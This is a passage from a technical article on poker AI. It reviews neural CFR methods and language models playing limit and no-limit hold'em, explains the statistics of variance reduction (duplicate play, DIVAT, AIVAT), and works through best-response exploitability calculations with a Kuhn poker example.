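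### What Deep CFR achieved

Brown and colleagues measured exploitability on flop hold'em, which is limit hold'em cut off after the second betting round. It has more than a billion information sets, and their network had 98,948 weights. Deep CFR reached 37 mbb/g and NFSP reached 47. They define exploitability as the sum over the two seats, so the averages would be half those figures. Deep CFR did about as well as an abstraction that grouped decisions into 3.6 million buckets and had the advantage of hand-designed poker features.

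For the full game, they reported only match results. The opponents were NFSP, which they had rebuilt with the same network design as Deep CFR, and three abstractions solved with a form of CFR. The table shows each row program's winnings in mbb/g, each with a margin of ±2.

| | Against NFSP | Against Deep CFR | Against 3.3 million buckets | Against 33 million | Against 330 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
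| Deep CFR | +43 | | +6 | −6 | −11 |
| NFSP | | −43 | −40 | −49 | −55 |

Deep CFR did 43 to 46 mbb/g better than NFSP against every abstraction, about the same as its 43 mbb/g win in their direct match. Brown and colleagues do not give the number of hands or explain the ±2, but a gap this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

The largest abstraction Deep CFR played against was roughly the same size as those the Alberta program Polaris used in its 2007 match, which the professionals finished slightly ahead. Brown and colleagues cite a later analysis with some of the luck removed, in which the professionals lost by about 52 mbb/g. Deep CFR's loss of 11 mbb/g to an abstraction of that size therefore suggests strong play. However, the University of Alberta's 2011 competition program had 5.8 billion information sets, about 18 times as many. Deep CFR did not face an opponent of that size, and Brown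 and colleagues did not report its exploitability in the full game.

### Later neural methods

Deep CFR needs a great deal of training. For limit hold'em, each iteration trained a new network from scratch with 32,000 updates of 20,000 examples each, or 640 million examples. One reason it needs so many is that the saved advantages are noisy. Each depends on how a few random cards and actions turned out, so the network needs very many of them to find the average.

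*Model-Free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (Liu, Li and Togelius, 2020) introduced Neural ReCFR-B, a method that does not use accumulated regrets. It estimates the values behind the regrets from the current average strategy. Much like Q-learning, it builds the estimate for one decision from the estimates for the player's next decisions, which reduces the noise. In limit hold'em, its value network used about 410,000 examples per iteration.

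On flop hold'em, Neural ReCFR-B reached an exploitability of 50.5 mbb/g. Deep CFR's exploitability fell slightly lower, to 47.0, but then rose to 73.0. Neural ReCFR-B needed less than a twenty-fifth as many training examples as Deep CFR to reach 100 mbb/g. NFSP stalled near that level.

Liu and colleagues then trained both methods on the full game for 20 days, each on one graphics processor and ten processor cores. They estimated exploitability with local best response, a program that looks for profitable replies without calculating the best one, so its winnings are a lower bound on the true figure. Neural ReCFR-B was exploitable for at least 600 mbb/g after one day, a level Deep CFR took nine days to reach. After 20 days, both estimates were about 300 mbb/g.

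That is a poor score. If Liu and colleagues summed the two seats, as their definition does, the average would be about 150 mbb/g. Even that minimum is higher than the 104.4 mbb/g exploitability of the strategy that ordinary CFR produced in Alberta's 2011 abstraction. Neither method seemed to have finished improving, so longer training might have produced much stronger strategies.

In a direct match over a million hands, Neural ReCFR-B beat Deep CFR by more than 150 mbb/g, although their minimum exploitability was about the same. The match results were reported with 95% confidence intervals.

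More recent neural work has mostly used other forms of poker. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) tested two new variants on flop hold'em over 20,000 matches against five rule-based programs. The new variants won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while DREAM, an earlier neural form of CFR, lost 2.0, and a version of Deep CFR that samples only one action at each decision lost 7.8. These scores measure performance against simple opponents, and a method could score well while remaining easy to exploit.

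Two papers tested programs for the two-player no-limit game against Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer competition. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its program won 33 ± 19 mbb per hand over a million hands, after 63 hours of training on four graphics processors. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) reports that its program played about as well as Slumbot after four days of training. Both programs learned by self-play and did not search ahead during a hand.

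*BluffJAX* compares two forms of NFSP with ReBeL, a program that combines learning with search, in two-player hold'em, but doesn't specify whether the game was limit or no-limit. The NFSP programs usually failed to break even against a ReBeL opponent that had trained on half as many samples.

### Language models that copied another program

A language model's training text gives it some knowledge of poker. Wang and colleagues studied whether a model could also learn to play well from examples in eight card games, including limit hold'em. They trained three openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and GLM4-9B.

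The examples for limit hold'em came from a DQN program that played 200,000 games against an opponent that acted at random. Wang and colleagues kept 400,000 decisions, turned each into text and trained the models to give the same action as the program. They then tested the models in 1,000 games. The toolkit they used, RLCard, scores the game in big blinds per hand.

| Model | Before training | Trained on limit hold'em | Trained on all eight games |
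| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.05 | 2.84 | 2.66 |
| Llama3.1-8B | −0.04 | 2.84 | 2.77 |
| GLM4-9B | 0.85 | 3.02 | 2.89 |

The models clearly learned something, but their scores are high mostly because the opponent was weak. Wang and colleagues list the random player as the opponent for limit hold'em. A win of 2.84 big blinds per hand is 2,840 mbb/g, more than fifty times what a strong professional aims for, and only a very bad opponent loses that quickly.

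Even models with no poker training made money. Five of the models that had trained only on Uno or the Chinese game DouDizhu scored exactly 1.14 at limit hold'em. The identical scores suggest that they all used the same simple strategy, such as calling every bet. GPT-4o, which Wang and colleagues tested without extra training, scored 0.60, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.24.

The choice of training examples probably taught the models never to fold, which is a serious mistake. To select good play, Wang and colleagues kept only the decisions of the player who won each game. A player who folds in a two-player hand loses it, so this filter removed every fold and left 400,000 examples of checking, calling, betting and raising. Never folding does little harm against a player who bets at random, but a good opponent would exploit it. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163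 mbb/g.

The teacher was also a poor example of equilibrium play. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of program that failed to approach an equilibrium in Leduc hold'em, and its examples came from games against a random player. Their results show that language models can imitate a program through text alone and can learn several games at once with little loss in performance, but not that the models play limit hold'em well.

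### Language models that reason and call a solver

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* tested language models in limit hold'em against stronger opponents: NFSP, DQN, Deep CFR and Deep Monte Carlo (DMC), a self-play method that learns from the final results of complete games. Each pair played 50 games, then repeated them with the same random seeds and the seats swapped.

The first eight rows show models without poker training. The last two show versions of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained themselves. The scores are totals over 100 games.

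| Model | NFSP | DQN | DMC | Deep CFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −131.5 | −232.5 | −136 | −323.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −53.5 | −188 | −144 | −101 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +6 | −53.5 | −73.5 | −57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −69 | −73.5 | −69 | −73.5 |
| Llama3-8B | +8 | −177.5 | −58 | −206.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +43 | 0 | −24 | −205 |
| GPT-4o | −40.5 | −45.5 | −32 | −167 |
| o4-mini | −105 | +111 | −58 | −117 |
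| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to reason | −77.5 | −82.5 | −80.5 | −70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a solver (ToolPoker) | +60.5 | +63 | +61.5 | −5 |

The paper gives the scores in chips, with blinds of 1 and 2, but many of the totals end in a half, and players win and lose only whole chips. The unit is therefore probably the big blind, which RLCard uses for its payoffs. A player who folded every hand would lose 75 big blinds over 100 games. Qwen3-8B lost between 69 and 73.5 to every opponent, so it may have been folding almost every hand. Thirteen of the 32 results for untrained models are worse than −75. If the unit is chips, folding every hand would lose 150 chips, and seven results are still worse than that.

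Differences between the better models mean little, because a player can win or lose 24 big blinds in a single hand and each pair played only 100 games. For example, o4-mini beat DQN by 111 and lost to NFSP by 105. However, every untrained model lost to Deep CFR.

The researchers also studied the models' written reasoning and found three kinds of mistake:

- The models relied on rules of thumb and did not work out the odds.
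- They got facts wrong. GPT-4o called a king and a ten a weak hand, although it wins about 60% of the time.
- They acted against their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that it should fold a ten and a three, and then raised.

To measure these faults, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of reasoning from each model on a scale from 0 to 2. In limit hold'em, the average grade rose from 0.81 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.70 for o4-mini. The grades are a rough guide at best, because GPT-4.1-mini also graded its own reasoning and GPT-5 helped write the "professional" samples that set the standard.

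The researchers then tried to train Qwen2.5-7B to play better. They first trained it on about 5,000 examples, with actions from a CFR+ solver and explanations written by a language model. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each action according to the regret a CFR solver calculated for it. The model's average loss across the four opponents in limit hold'em fell from 121.6 to 77.6. Over 100 games against CFR+, the trained model lost only 2 in Kuhn poker but 34 in Leduc hold'em. Its explanations sounded more professional, but its factual accuracy improved only slightly.

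In their second approach, ToolPoker, the model queries a program before acting. The program returns a solver's recommended action and figures such as the hand's chance of winning. Training rewards the model for choosing the solver's action and for calling the tool correctly. ToolPoker beat three of the opponents in limit hold'em by more than 60 and lost to Deep CFR by 5. In Leduc hold'em it lost to CFR+ by 3. The researchers attribute these small losses to occasional failed tool calls.

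ToolPoker's good results therefore come mainly from the solver. Its small language model learned when to consult the solver and how to explain the solver's advice, but not how to find the right action by itself. The untrained models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do without a solver.

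### The missing match against Cepheus

None of these limit hold'em studies reports a match against Cepheus, although all of them appeared after it was published in 2015. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* used Deep CFR as its strongest opponent because the researchers judged that CFR+ would take too much computation for the full game, though the Alberta group had already done that computation.

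A long match against Cepheus would give a useful lower bound on a program's exploitability. If a program loses 100 mbb/g to Cepheus on average over both seats, it is exploitable for at least 100 mbb/g, because a best response wins at least as much as Cepheus does. Breaking even would prove much less, because Cepheus does not adjust to its opponent and, like Ann's equilibrium strategy in the river model, wins nothing extra from some mistakes.

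## Chance and the number of hands a fair comparison needs

A match against Cepheus would have to be long to reveal much about a player's skill, because luck affects the result of a single hand far more than skill does. Ann won eight big blinds in the sample hand because an ace came on the river. With most other river cards, she would have lost six.

The standard deviation measures this spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance between one hand's result and the long-run average. For two strong players of limit hold'em, Johanson puts it at about 5,000 mbb, or five big blinds. Researchers often want to detect skill gaps of 10 to 50 mbb/g, so the standard deviation of one hand is 100 to 500 times the gap.

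### From hands to a margin of error

Good and bad luck cancel over many hands, but slowly. If one hand has standard deviation s, the average of n independent hands has a standard deviation of s/√n, known as the standard error. The measured average falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true average 95% of the time, which gives the 95% interval:

measured average ± 1.96 × s / √n

For 100,000 hands, √n is about 316, so the margin is 1.96 × 5,000 / 316 = 31 mbb/g. Solving for n gives the number of hands that produce a chosen margin w:

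n = (1.96 × s / w)²

| Margin (mbb/g) | Hands | Playing time at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ±980 | 100 | Half an hour |
| ±310 | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| ±98 | 10,000 | 4 days |
| ±50 | 38,000 | 16 days |
| ±31 | 100,000 | 6 weeks |
| ±10 | 960,000 | 400 days |
| ±1 | 96 million | 110 years |

Visitors to the Cepheus website played 3,564,094 hands against it, and Bowling and colleagues report that Cepheus won 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g. The formula gives the same margin with a standard deviation of 5,000. They point out that 100,000 ordinary hands would be too few to measure how much most of Alberta's older programs lose to Cepheus, because those losses range from 8 to 27 mbb/g and the margin would be 31 mbb/g.

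The hand counts in the table are minimums. If one player really is 50 mbb/g better and the match lasts 38,000 hands, the measured gap will be below 50 about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. To give the better player an 80% chance of a clear result, the formula needs 2.8 in place of 1.96, which means about 78,000 hands for a gap of 50 and almost two million for a gap of 10.

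### A lifetime of poker

The same arithmetic supplied the standard for calling the game "essentially" solved. Cepheus is not exactly perfect, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anyone could notice the difference in a lifetime. They imagined an opponent who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and who always plays the best response to the strategy. That comes to

200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands

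The square root of this number is about 7,831, so the standard error after a lifetime of play is 5,000 / 7,831 = 0.64 mbb/g. The test is one-sided because it only checks whether the opponent is winning, so the 95% cut-off is 1.64 standard errors instead of 1.96. The threshold is therefore 1.64 × 0.64, or about 1 mbb/g.

Cepheus loses 0.986 mbb/g on average to its best response, which is about 1.5 standard errors over 70 years of play. The best response would still have roughly a 6% chance of finishing behind.

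### Playing the same cards twice

A person can't play 960,000 hands against a program, so researchers look for ways to remove some of the luck. The oldest method is the duplicate match, in which the same cards are dealt twice with the seats swapped, so a player who gets aces the first time faces them the second time.

Suppose Ann and Ben's sample hand is half of a duplicate pair. In the other half, a copy of Ann holds the king and nine of hearts, and a copy of Ben holds the ace and eight of spades. If the betting goes the same way, Ann's side wins 80 units in one room and loses 80 in the other, so the luck of the ace cancels out. If Ann's copy instead folds to the last bet, it loses only 60, and Ann's side finishes the pair 20 units ahead because of a difference in play, not the ace.

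Programs can clear their memory and replay the same cards. People would remember the cards, so a match against humans needs two teammates in separate rooms, each playing against a copy of the program.

For strong players, Johanson gives a standard deviation of about 1,800 mbb for the average of the two hands in a duplicate pair. The average of two unrelated hands would have a standard deviation of about 3,500 mbb, so duplicate play needs roughly a quarter as many hands for the same precision. A margin of ±50 mbb/g takes about 10,000 hands instead of 38,000. Some luck remains because the betting rarely goes the same way in both hands, and one different call can lead to a much larger pot.

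At a standard deviation of 1,800, the formula also gives a margin of about ±50 big blinds on each of the language models' 100-hand scores in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* The results of weak, erratic players probably vary more. If those scores are in big blinds, the losses of more than 100 are probably not due to chance.

### Polaris against professionals

The University of Alberta used duplicate play in both contests between its program Polaris and professional players. The 2007 event, at the AAAI conference, had four matches of 500 duplicate pairs, a total of 4,000 hands. In each match, Phil Laak or Ali Eslami played in front of an audience while the other played in a hotel room. The organisers knew the result would probably not be statistically significant, so they set a winning margin. A side won a match if its combined score was more than 25 big blinds ahead, and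 anything closer was a tie.

Polaris finished the four matches about 7 big blinds up, 92 up, 82 down and 57 down, which counted as a tie, a win and two losses. Over all 4,000 hands it lost 10 mbb/g.

In 2008 an improved Polaris played six matches of the same length against a team of limit specialists, two online and four in Las Vegas. One opponent was Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely regarded as the best in the world at this game. Polaris lost the first match by about 25.5 big blinds, just beyond the limit for a tie, and finished the other five at +120, +5, −50, +56 and +89.5 big blinds. Overall it won three matches, lost two and tied one, with an average win of about 33 mbb/g.

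The 25-big-blind margin needed to win a match was far too small to separate skill from luck. Over 500 duplicate pairs, it equals 25 mbb/g, while the standard error is about 80 mbb/g, so two equal sides would have produced a "winner" in about three matches out of four. For each event as a whole, the 95% margin of error was about ±78 mbb/g in 2007 and ±67 mbb/g in 2008. Neither result shows which side was better, and the scores rule out only very large differences, such as Polaris losing by 100 mbb/g in 2007.

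### Subtracting the luck of the deal

An analyst can also remove luck from hands already played, without the extra hands that a duplicate match uses to remove some of it. In 2006 Martin Zinkevich and others at Alberta introduced DIVAT for this purpose. After each deal, it estimates how much the new cards changed the players' prospects and subtracts that change from the score. DIVAT bases the estimate on a value function defined by poker experts, which assigns an expected result to every situation.

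The surprising part is that a poor value function doesn't bias the result. Suppose a card is about to come, and outcome o has known probability p(o). Choose any function u of the outcome. When o happens, add this correction to the player's winnings X:

c(o) = Σ p(o′) u(o′) − u(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o′, so it is the average value of u before the card comes. The correction is therefore the expected value minus the value that actually arrived, which makes it negative after good luck and positive after bad luck. Its own average is

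Σ p(o) c(o) = Σ p(o′) u(o′) − Σ p(o) u(o) = 0

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and c averages zero, so X + c has the same average as X. If several cards are dealt in turn, the same argument applies to each one, given everything that happened before it.

Ann's river card shows how this works. Before it came, she had a pair of eights, Ben had a pair of kings, and each had put 60 units in the pot. Of the 44 cards left in the deck, three aces and two eights would win for her. Suppose she wins 80 units when one of those five comes, because Ben calls a last bet, and loses 60 otherwise. The value function can be a crude guess that ignores the last bet, with +60 for a winning card and −60 for any other. Its average over the 44 cards is 60 × (5 − 39) / 44 = −46.4.

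| | An ace or an eight | Any other card | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 5/44 | 39/44 | | |
| Ann's winnings | +80 | −60 | −44.1 | 44.4 |
| Correction | −106.4 | +13.6 | 0 | |
| Corrected winnings | −26.4 | −46.4 | −44.1 | 6.3 |
| Corrected with the guess reversed | +186.4 | −73.6 | −44.1 | 82.5 |

The crude guess cuts the standard deviation to a seventh and leaves the average unchanged. The last row uses a value function that wrongly treats aces and eights as bad for Ann. It nearly doubles the standard deviation but also leaves the average unchanged. A bad value function therefore means that a comparison needs more hands, but it doesn't favour either player.

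The proof requires the analyst to know the probabilities, which is easy for a shuffled deck, and to fix the value function before seeing the card. If the analyst tries several value functions on a finished match and keeps the one that gives the most flattering result, the correction no longer averages zero.

DIVAT also needs both players' cards, including those of a player who folded. It does not require knowledge of either player's strategy, so it works for matches between people.

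### Scoring the hands a player might have held

Ben cannot see Ann's cards, so he would have responded to the same bets in the same way whatever she held. If Ann is a program, the analyst knows how often she would have made those bets with every other hand. One observed deal can therefore provide results for many hands that Ann never received. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) shows how to weight these imaginary results so that the average stays correct.

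The river model from earlier shows the method. At equilibrium, Ann bets all her winners and one loser in seven, so seven of her bets in eight are winners. Suppose she bets and Ben calls. Her actual result is +80 or −80, but the weighted result is

7/8 × 80 + 1/8 × (−80) = 60

She scores 60 whichever hand she had. She also scores 60 if Ben folds. If she checks, she must have a losing hand and scores −60. The long-run average is still 8.6 units, but the standard deviation per hand falls from 70 to 59.

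The analyst can treat folds in a similar way. If Ann called a bet that she would sometimes have folded to, the analyst knows exactly how much she would have lost by folding and can include that result with the right weight.

Bowling and colleagues tested these methods in 2008 on a million hands of limit hold'em between two of their own programs, S2298 and PsOpti4, with all the cards visible. BC-DIVAT is a simpler version of DIVAT that values each situation as if every remaining round had one bet and a call. The combined method uses BC-DIVAT, imaginary cards and imaginary folds.

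| Method | Standard deviation (mbb) | Reduction in hands needed | Information needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw winnings | 5,103 | None | The score |
| Imaginary cards | 4,213 | 1.5 times | Both players' cards, one player's strategy |
| BC-DIVAT | 2,891 | 3.1 times | Both players' cards |
| DIVAT | 1,935 | 7.0 times | Both players' cards |
| Combined | 1,778 | 8.2 times | Both players' cards, one player's strategy |

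The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation to about a third reduces the number of hands by a factor of seven or eight. A margin of error of ±50 mbb/g takes 40,000 hands with raw winnings and about 4,900 with the combined method. Imaginary folds did not reduce the standard deviation on their own (5,126 mbb/g), but they helped when combined with other techniques.

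The lifetime criterion assumes that the observer counts only chips won and lost. If an observer with complete records reduced the standard deviation to 1,778, the threshold after 61 million hands would be about 0.4 mbb/g, and the observer could probably tell that Cepheus, at 0.986, was not perfect.

Importance sampling can also rate a strategy using hands played by a different one, by reweighting those hands. The estimate is much noisier, because a betting sequence that is rare for the strategy that played may be common for the one being rated, and a single hand can then get an enormous weight. When a program called CFR8 was rated from the hands of S2298, the standard deviation was 62,543 with plain reweighting and 2,514 with the combined method. In the 2008 match, Polaris used a version of this technique to choose among its five strategies during play.

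### When folded cards stay hidden

During a real match, Polaris could not see the cards of an opponent who folded. Correcting the score only when a hand reaches a showdown, and counting plain winnings when somebody folds, invalidates the proof. The corrections average zero only over all the cards that could be dealt, and the cards influence who folds.

In Ann's river example, suppose Ben now folds to her bet whenever an ace or an eight comes, so she wins 60 and nobody sees his cards. All the other cards lead to a showdown. Her true average is −46.4 units. With the compromise, the five lucky cards count in full at +60, while the result for each unlucky card is raised by 13.6. The estimate comes to −34.3, which is 12 units, or 1.2 big blinds, too high because the compromise corrects for Ann's bad luck but not for her good luck.

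Bowling and colleagues measured the same effect by hiding the folded cards in their million hands. DIVAT then overrated or underrated S2298 by 81 ± 9 mbb/g on average, more than the 50 mbb/g that a professional aims to win. Over a match of 1,000 hands, its typical error was still smaller than that of raw winnings, at 119 mbb/g against 161. But playing more hands does not reduce a bias, and by their figures raw winnings become more accurate after about 2,800 hands. Imaginary cards alone had a bias of 5 ± 13 mbb/g, too small to tell from zero, though no proof guarantees that this method is unbiased.

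### A second look at the Polaris matches

The organisers had a record of every card, and the Alberta group knew Polaris's strategy, so Johanson could reanalyse both events in a 2016 thesis, first with DIVAT alone and then with DIVAT and importance sampling together. The table pools Johanson's match-by-match figures, in mbb/g from Polaris's side, with 95% margins.

| Event | Chips won | DIVAT | DIVAT and importance sampling |
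| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | −10 ± 78 | +23 ± 57 | +52 ± 27 |
| 2008 | +33 ± 67 | +40 ± 50 | +61 ± 27 |

The last column for 2008 covers five of the six matches, because a technical error lost the record of which strategy Polaris used in the first match. With most of the luck removed, Polaris comes out ahead in both years, even in the event that it lost. Johanson found an advantage for Polaris in all four 2007 matches, three of them significant on a one-sided 95% test. In 2008, three of the five were significant.

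Johanson helped to build Polaris, but the later analysis had little room to favour one side because its method dates from 2008 and is provably correct on average. The professionals won the 2007 event under rules both sides had accepted. Chip counts from 4,000 hands could not have shown that Polaris played better, and the evidence for that comes from the later analysis.

### AIVAT and the luck of a player's own choices

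Good players mix their actions at random, and DIVAT and importance sampling don't correct for the luck in those choices. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), short for "action-informed value assessment tool", adds a correction for it. If the analyst knows the probability of each action a program might take, the program's choices can be treated like cards dealt with known odds, so the proof that the correction averages zero applies to them too.

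The river model is simple enough for AIVAT to remove all the luck. Averaged over her possible hands, Ann's score is +60 when she bets and −60 when she checks. She bets four times in seven, so her average before acting is 60/7, or about 8.6. The correction is therefore 8.6 − 60 = −51.4 after a bet and 8.6 + 60 = +68.6 after a check. With the correction added, every hand scores exactly 60/7 units, the value of the game, so one hand would be enough to measure it.

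This works perfectly because the value function is exact and Ann bluffs at the equilibrium rate, so her weighted score after a bet is the same whether Ben calls or folds. In real games, how much the method reduces the noise depends on how accurate the value function is. On Leduc hold'em, with values from a nearly exact solution, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation by 99.8% when an equilibrium strategy played itself. The reduction was 75% when the opponent called or raised at random, because the values fit that play less well.

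Their larger tests used two-player no-limit hold'em, where pots can be much bigger. In a million hands between programs, raw winnings had a standard deviation of about 26 chips. An earlier version of the paper, *AIVAT* by Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017), gives the big blind as two chips, so this is 13 big blinds, compared with five in limit. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation to 10.6 big blinds, adding imaginary hands reduced it to 8.0, and AIVAT reduced it to 4.0. With AIVAT's reduction of about 68%, a match needs a tenth as many hands for the same precision.

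The best result came from DeepStack's match against 33 professionals, over 44,852 hands. DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/g in chips, or 486 ± 40 after AIVAT's correction. Burch and colleagues report that AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85% and the number of hands needed by a factor of 44, although the two margins imply a factor of about 30. AIVAT even made it possible to judge results against individual opponents. Over 3,000 hands against Dmitry Lesnoy, DeepStack lost 87 ± 753 mbb/g in chips, but its corrected result was a win of 411 ± 138.

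Burch and colleagues did not test AIVAT on limit hold'em, so the tenfold and 44-fold savings cannot be assumed to hold there. The method should still work, because its proof does not depend on bet size. It requires the folded cards. It also requires the action probabilities of at least one player, so it cannot be used for matches between two people. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) lists Pluribus's match against five professionals and several years of the Annual Computer Poker Competition among AIVAT's main uses.

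### Stopping when the result looks good

All these margins assume that the length of the match was fixed in advance. A tester who keeps checking the interval during play and stops as soon as one side is significantly ahead has many chances to declare a winner by luck. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) simulated a leaderboard of equal players. Stopping at the first significant lead produced a false winner 61% of the time, even though each check used a 95% confidence interval.

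A confidence sequence solves this problem with a series of wider intervals that are valid together, so a tester can check the results after every hand and stop at any time. Wider intervals require more hands, but AIVAT reduces the number needed. In 71,439 hands of no-limit hold'em by 15 language-model players, AIVAT cut the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by a median factor of 54. Reaching a margin of one big blind per hand took a median of 74 times as many hands without the correction as with it. The confidence sequence used there is only approximately valid for short matches. With a stricter kind that has an exact guarantee, AIVAT reduced the number of hands by a factor of only 1.37, because that kind has to allow for the largest possible win or loss, however rare.

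The number of hands matters more now that the players may be expensive language models. In the *PokerSkill* (2026) tests, each no-limit hand cost about $0.30 with GPT-5.5 and $0.07 with Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Each experiment used AIVAT and at least 5,000 hands. At $0.30 a hand, the 960,000 raw hands needed for a margin of ±10 mbb/g in limit hold'em would cost $288,000.

### One hundred hands against Slumbot

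Some researchers still publish rankings from very short matches. An appendix to *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, February 2026) reports results for nine language models that each played 100 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the program Slumbot. The paper gives no margins of error.

The table lists these scores "vs. Slumbot", in big blinds per hand:

| Model | Score |
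| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +2.785 |
| GPT-5-mini | +2.175 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +2.135 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.360 |
| Claude 4 | +1.010 |
| Claude 3.5 | +0.280 |
| GPT-5 | +0.120 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −0.905 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.795 |

Luck is a simpler explanation than skill for why a very small model beat a former competition champion by 2,785 mbb/g and did far better than GPT-5. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, the margin of error after 100 hands is about ±2.5 big blinds per hand, nearly as large as the top score. Nine equally skilled players would differ by about 3.9 big blinds per hand between best and worst, on average, and here the spread was 4.6. The standard deviation in the professionals' match against DeepStack was closer to 24 big blinds, and at that level chance alone would usually produce a spread larger than 4.6.

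The scores have other problems. A separate column gives each model's average return, which is −3.52 big blinds per hand for Qwen3-1.7B. The two columns rank the models differently, and Xia and colleagues do not explain how the columns differ. When the software could not read a model's answer, the software checked or called by default. This happened in 125 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's 232 decisions, so more than half of the actions recorded for that model were defaults.

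The *GTO Wizard Benchmark* tested language models at the same game over 5,000 hands each, using AIVAT. Its strongest model, GPT-5.3, lost 160 ± 30 mbb/g to a program far stronger than Slumbot, and GPT-4 lost 1,362 ± 256. The team describes the ± figures as standard deviations of the match, so 95% margins would be about twice as wide. Even with those margins, 5,000 hands are easily enough to separate these two models, but not to separate GPT-5.3 from GPT-5.4, which lost 178 ± 37. Without AIVAT, and with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, separating two models whose true results differ by 100 mbb/g would take about 130,000 hands for each.

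## Measuring a strategy against its worst possible opponent

A match shows only how a program does against one opponent, even if the scoring removes the luck. Exploitability measures how the program would do against its worst possible opponent. Nobody could calculate exploitability for a serious limit hold'em program until 2011, after Polaris had already beaten professionals.

### A best response in a one-card game

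Kuhn poker is small enough to do the calculation by hand. The deck has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one unit, and the game allows a single bet of one unit. Ann acts first. If she bets, Ben calls or folds. If she passes, Ben either passes, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and then Ann calls or folds.

Suppose Ben knows that Ann plays as follows:

- With a king, she always bets.
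- With a queen, she passes, and she calls a bet two times in three.
- With a jack, she bluffs half the time. Otherwise she passes and folds to a bet.

This would be perfect play if she bluffed with one jack in three instead of one in two. Ben's best response comes from a walk down the game tree and back up:

1. On the way down, keep track of how likely Ann's strategy is to reach each point with each card. These are the reach probabilities. After a bet they are 1/2 for the jack, 0 for the queen and 1 for the king. After a pass they are 1/2, 1 and 0.
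2. At each possible end of the hand, take each card Ben might hold. Multiply what he wins against each of Ann's cards by that card's reach probability, and add up the results.
3. On the way back up, keep the better action for each of Ben's cards wherever he has a choice. Wherever Ann acts, just add the branches, because the reach probabilities already include how often she takes each one.

| Ben's card | Ann bets, Ben folds | Ann bets, Ben calls | Ann passes, Ben passes | Ann passes, Ben bets |
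| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jack | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | −1.5 | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| King | −0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.17 |

If Ben has a queen and Ann bets, for example, folding loses 1 whichever card she has, so it is worth 1/2 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. Calling wins 2 from a jack and loses 2 to a king, so it is worth 1/2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −1, and he should call. The values of his best choices for all three cards add up to 2/3, and there are six equally likely deals, so Ben wins an average of 1/9 of a unit per hand. If Ann had played perfectly, he would have won only 1/18. Her extra bluffs therefore lose her another 1/18 of a unit per hand in this seat.

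Ben doesn't see Ann's card, so he has to choose one action for each card he holds. If the calculation let him choose separately for each deal, he would call with his queen when Ann had a jack and fold it when she had a king, and he would seem to win 1/6 of a unit more than he can.

### From ten years to a day

Done this way, the calculation examines every state of the game once. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 states by the count Johanson and colleagues used in 2011, so the calculation would take ten years at three billion states a second. They made four changes that speed it up without changing its result.

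The largest speedup came from walking the public tree, which is the game as an onlooker sees it, with the betting and the public cards but no private cards. The older method looks up the opponent's reach probabilities again for every hand the best responder might hold, even though they are the same each time because the opponent cannot see that hand. The table for Ben uses this shortcut, with one set of reach probabilities for all three of his cards. In hold'em a player may have any of 1,326 starting hands, so the program sends one list of up to 1,326 probabilities down the tree and gets back one list of values. Strategies can fill many gigabytes on disk, and looking them up was a bottleneck. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the change made the calculation about 110 times faster.

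The next step was to speed up showdowns. After the river card, each player can hold 1,081 hands, and comparing every pair takes more than a million steps. It is quicker to sort the hands by strength once, then go through them from weakest to strongest, keeping running totals of how likely the opponent is to have a weaker or stronger hand. In the one-card game, when Ann bets, the total for weaker cards is 0 for Ben's jack and 1/2 for his queen or king. The total for stronger cards is 1 for his jack or queen and 0 for his king. Calling is worth twice the difference, which gives the −2, −1 and +1 in the table without comparing pairs.

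In real hold'em, the opponent cannot hold either of the best responder's two cards. The program therefore subtracts the hands that contain either card, then adds back the hand that contains both, which it has subtracted twice. This gives exactly the same answer as comparing every pair of hands. It is 7.7 times faster, including the sorting, because one sort can be reused for every betting sequence on the same public cards.

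Merging public cards that differ only in suit names made the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The program evaluates one version and multiplies its value by the number of deals it represents. This is valid only if the strategy plays all the versions the same way.

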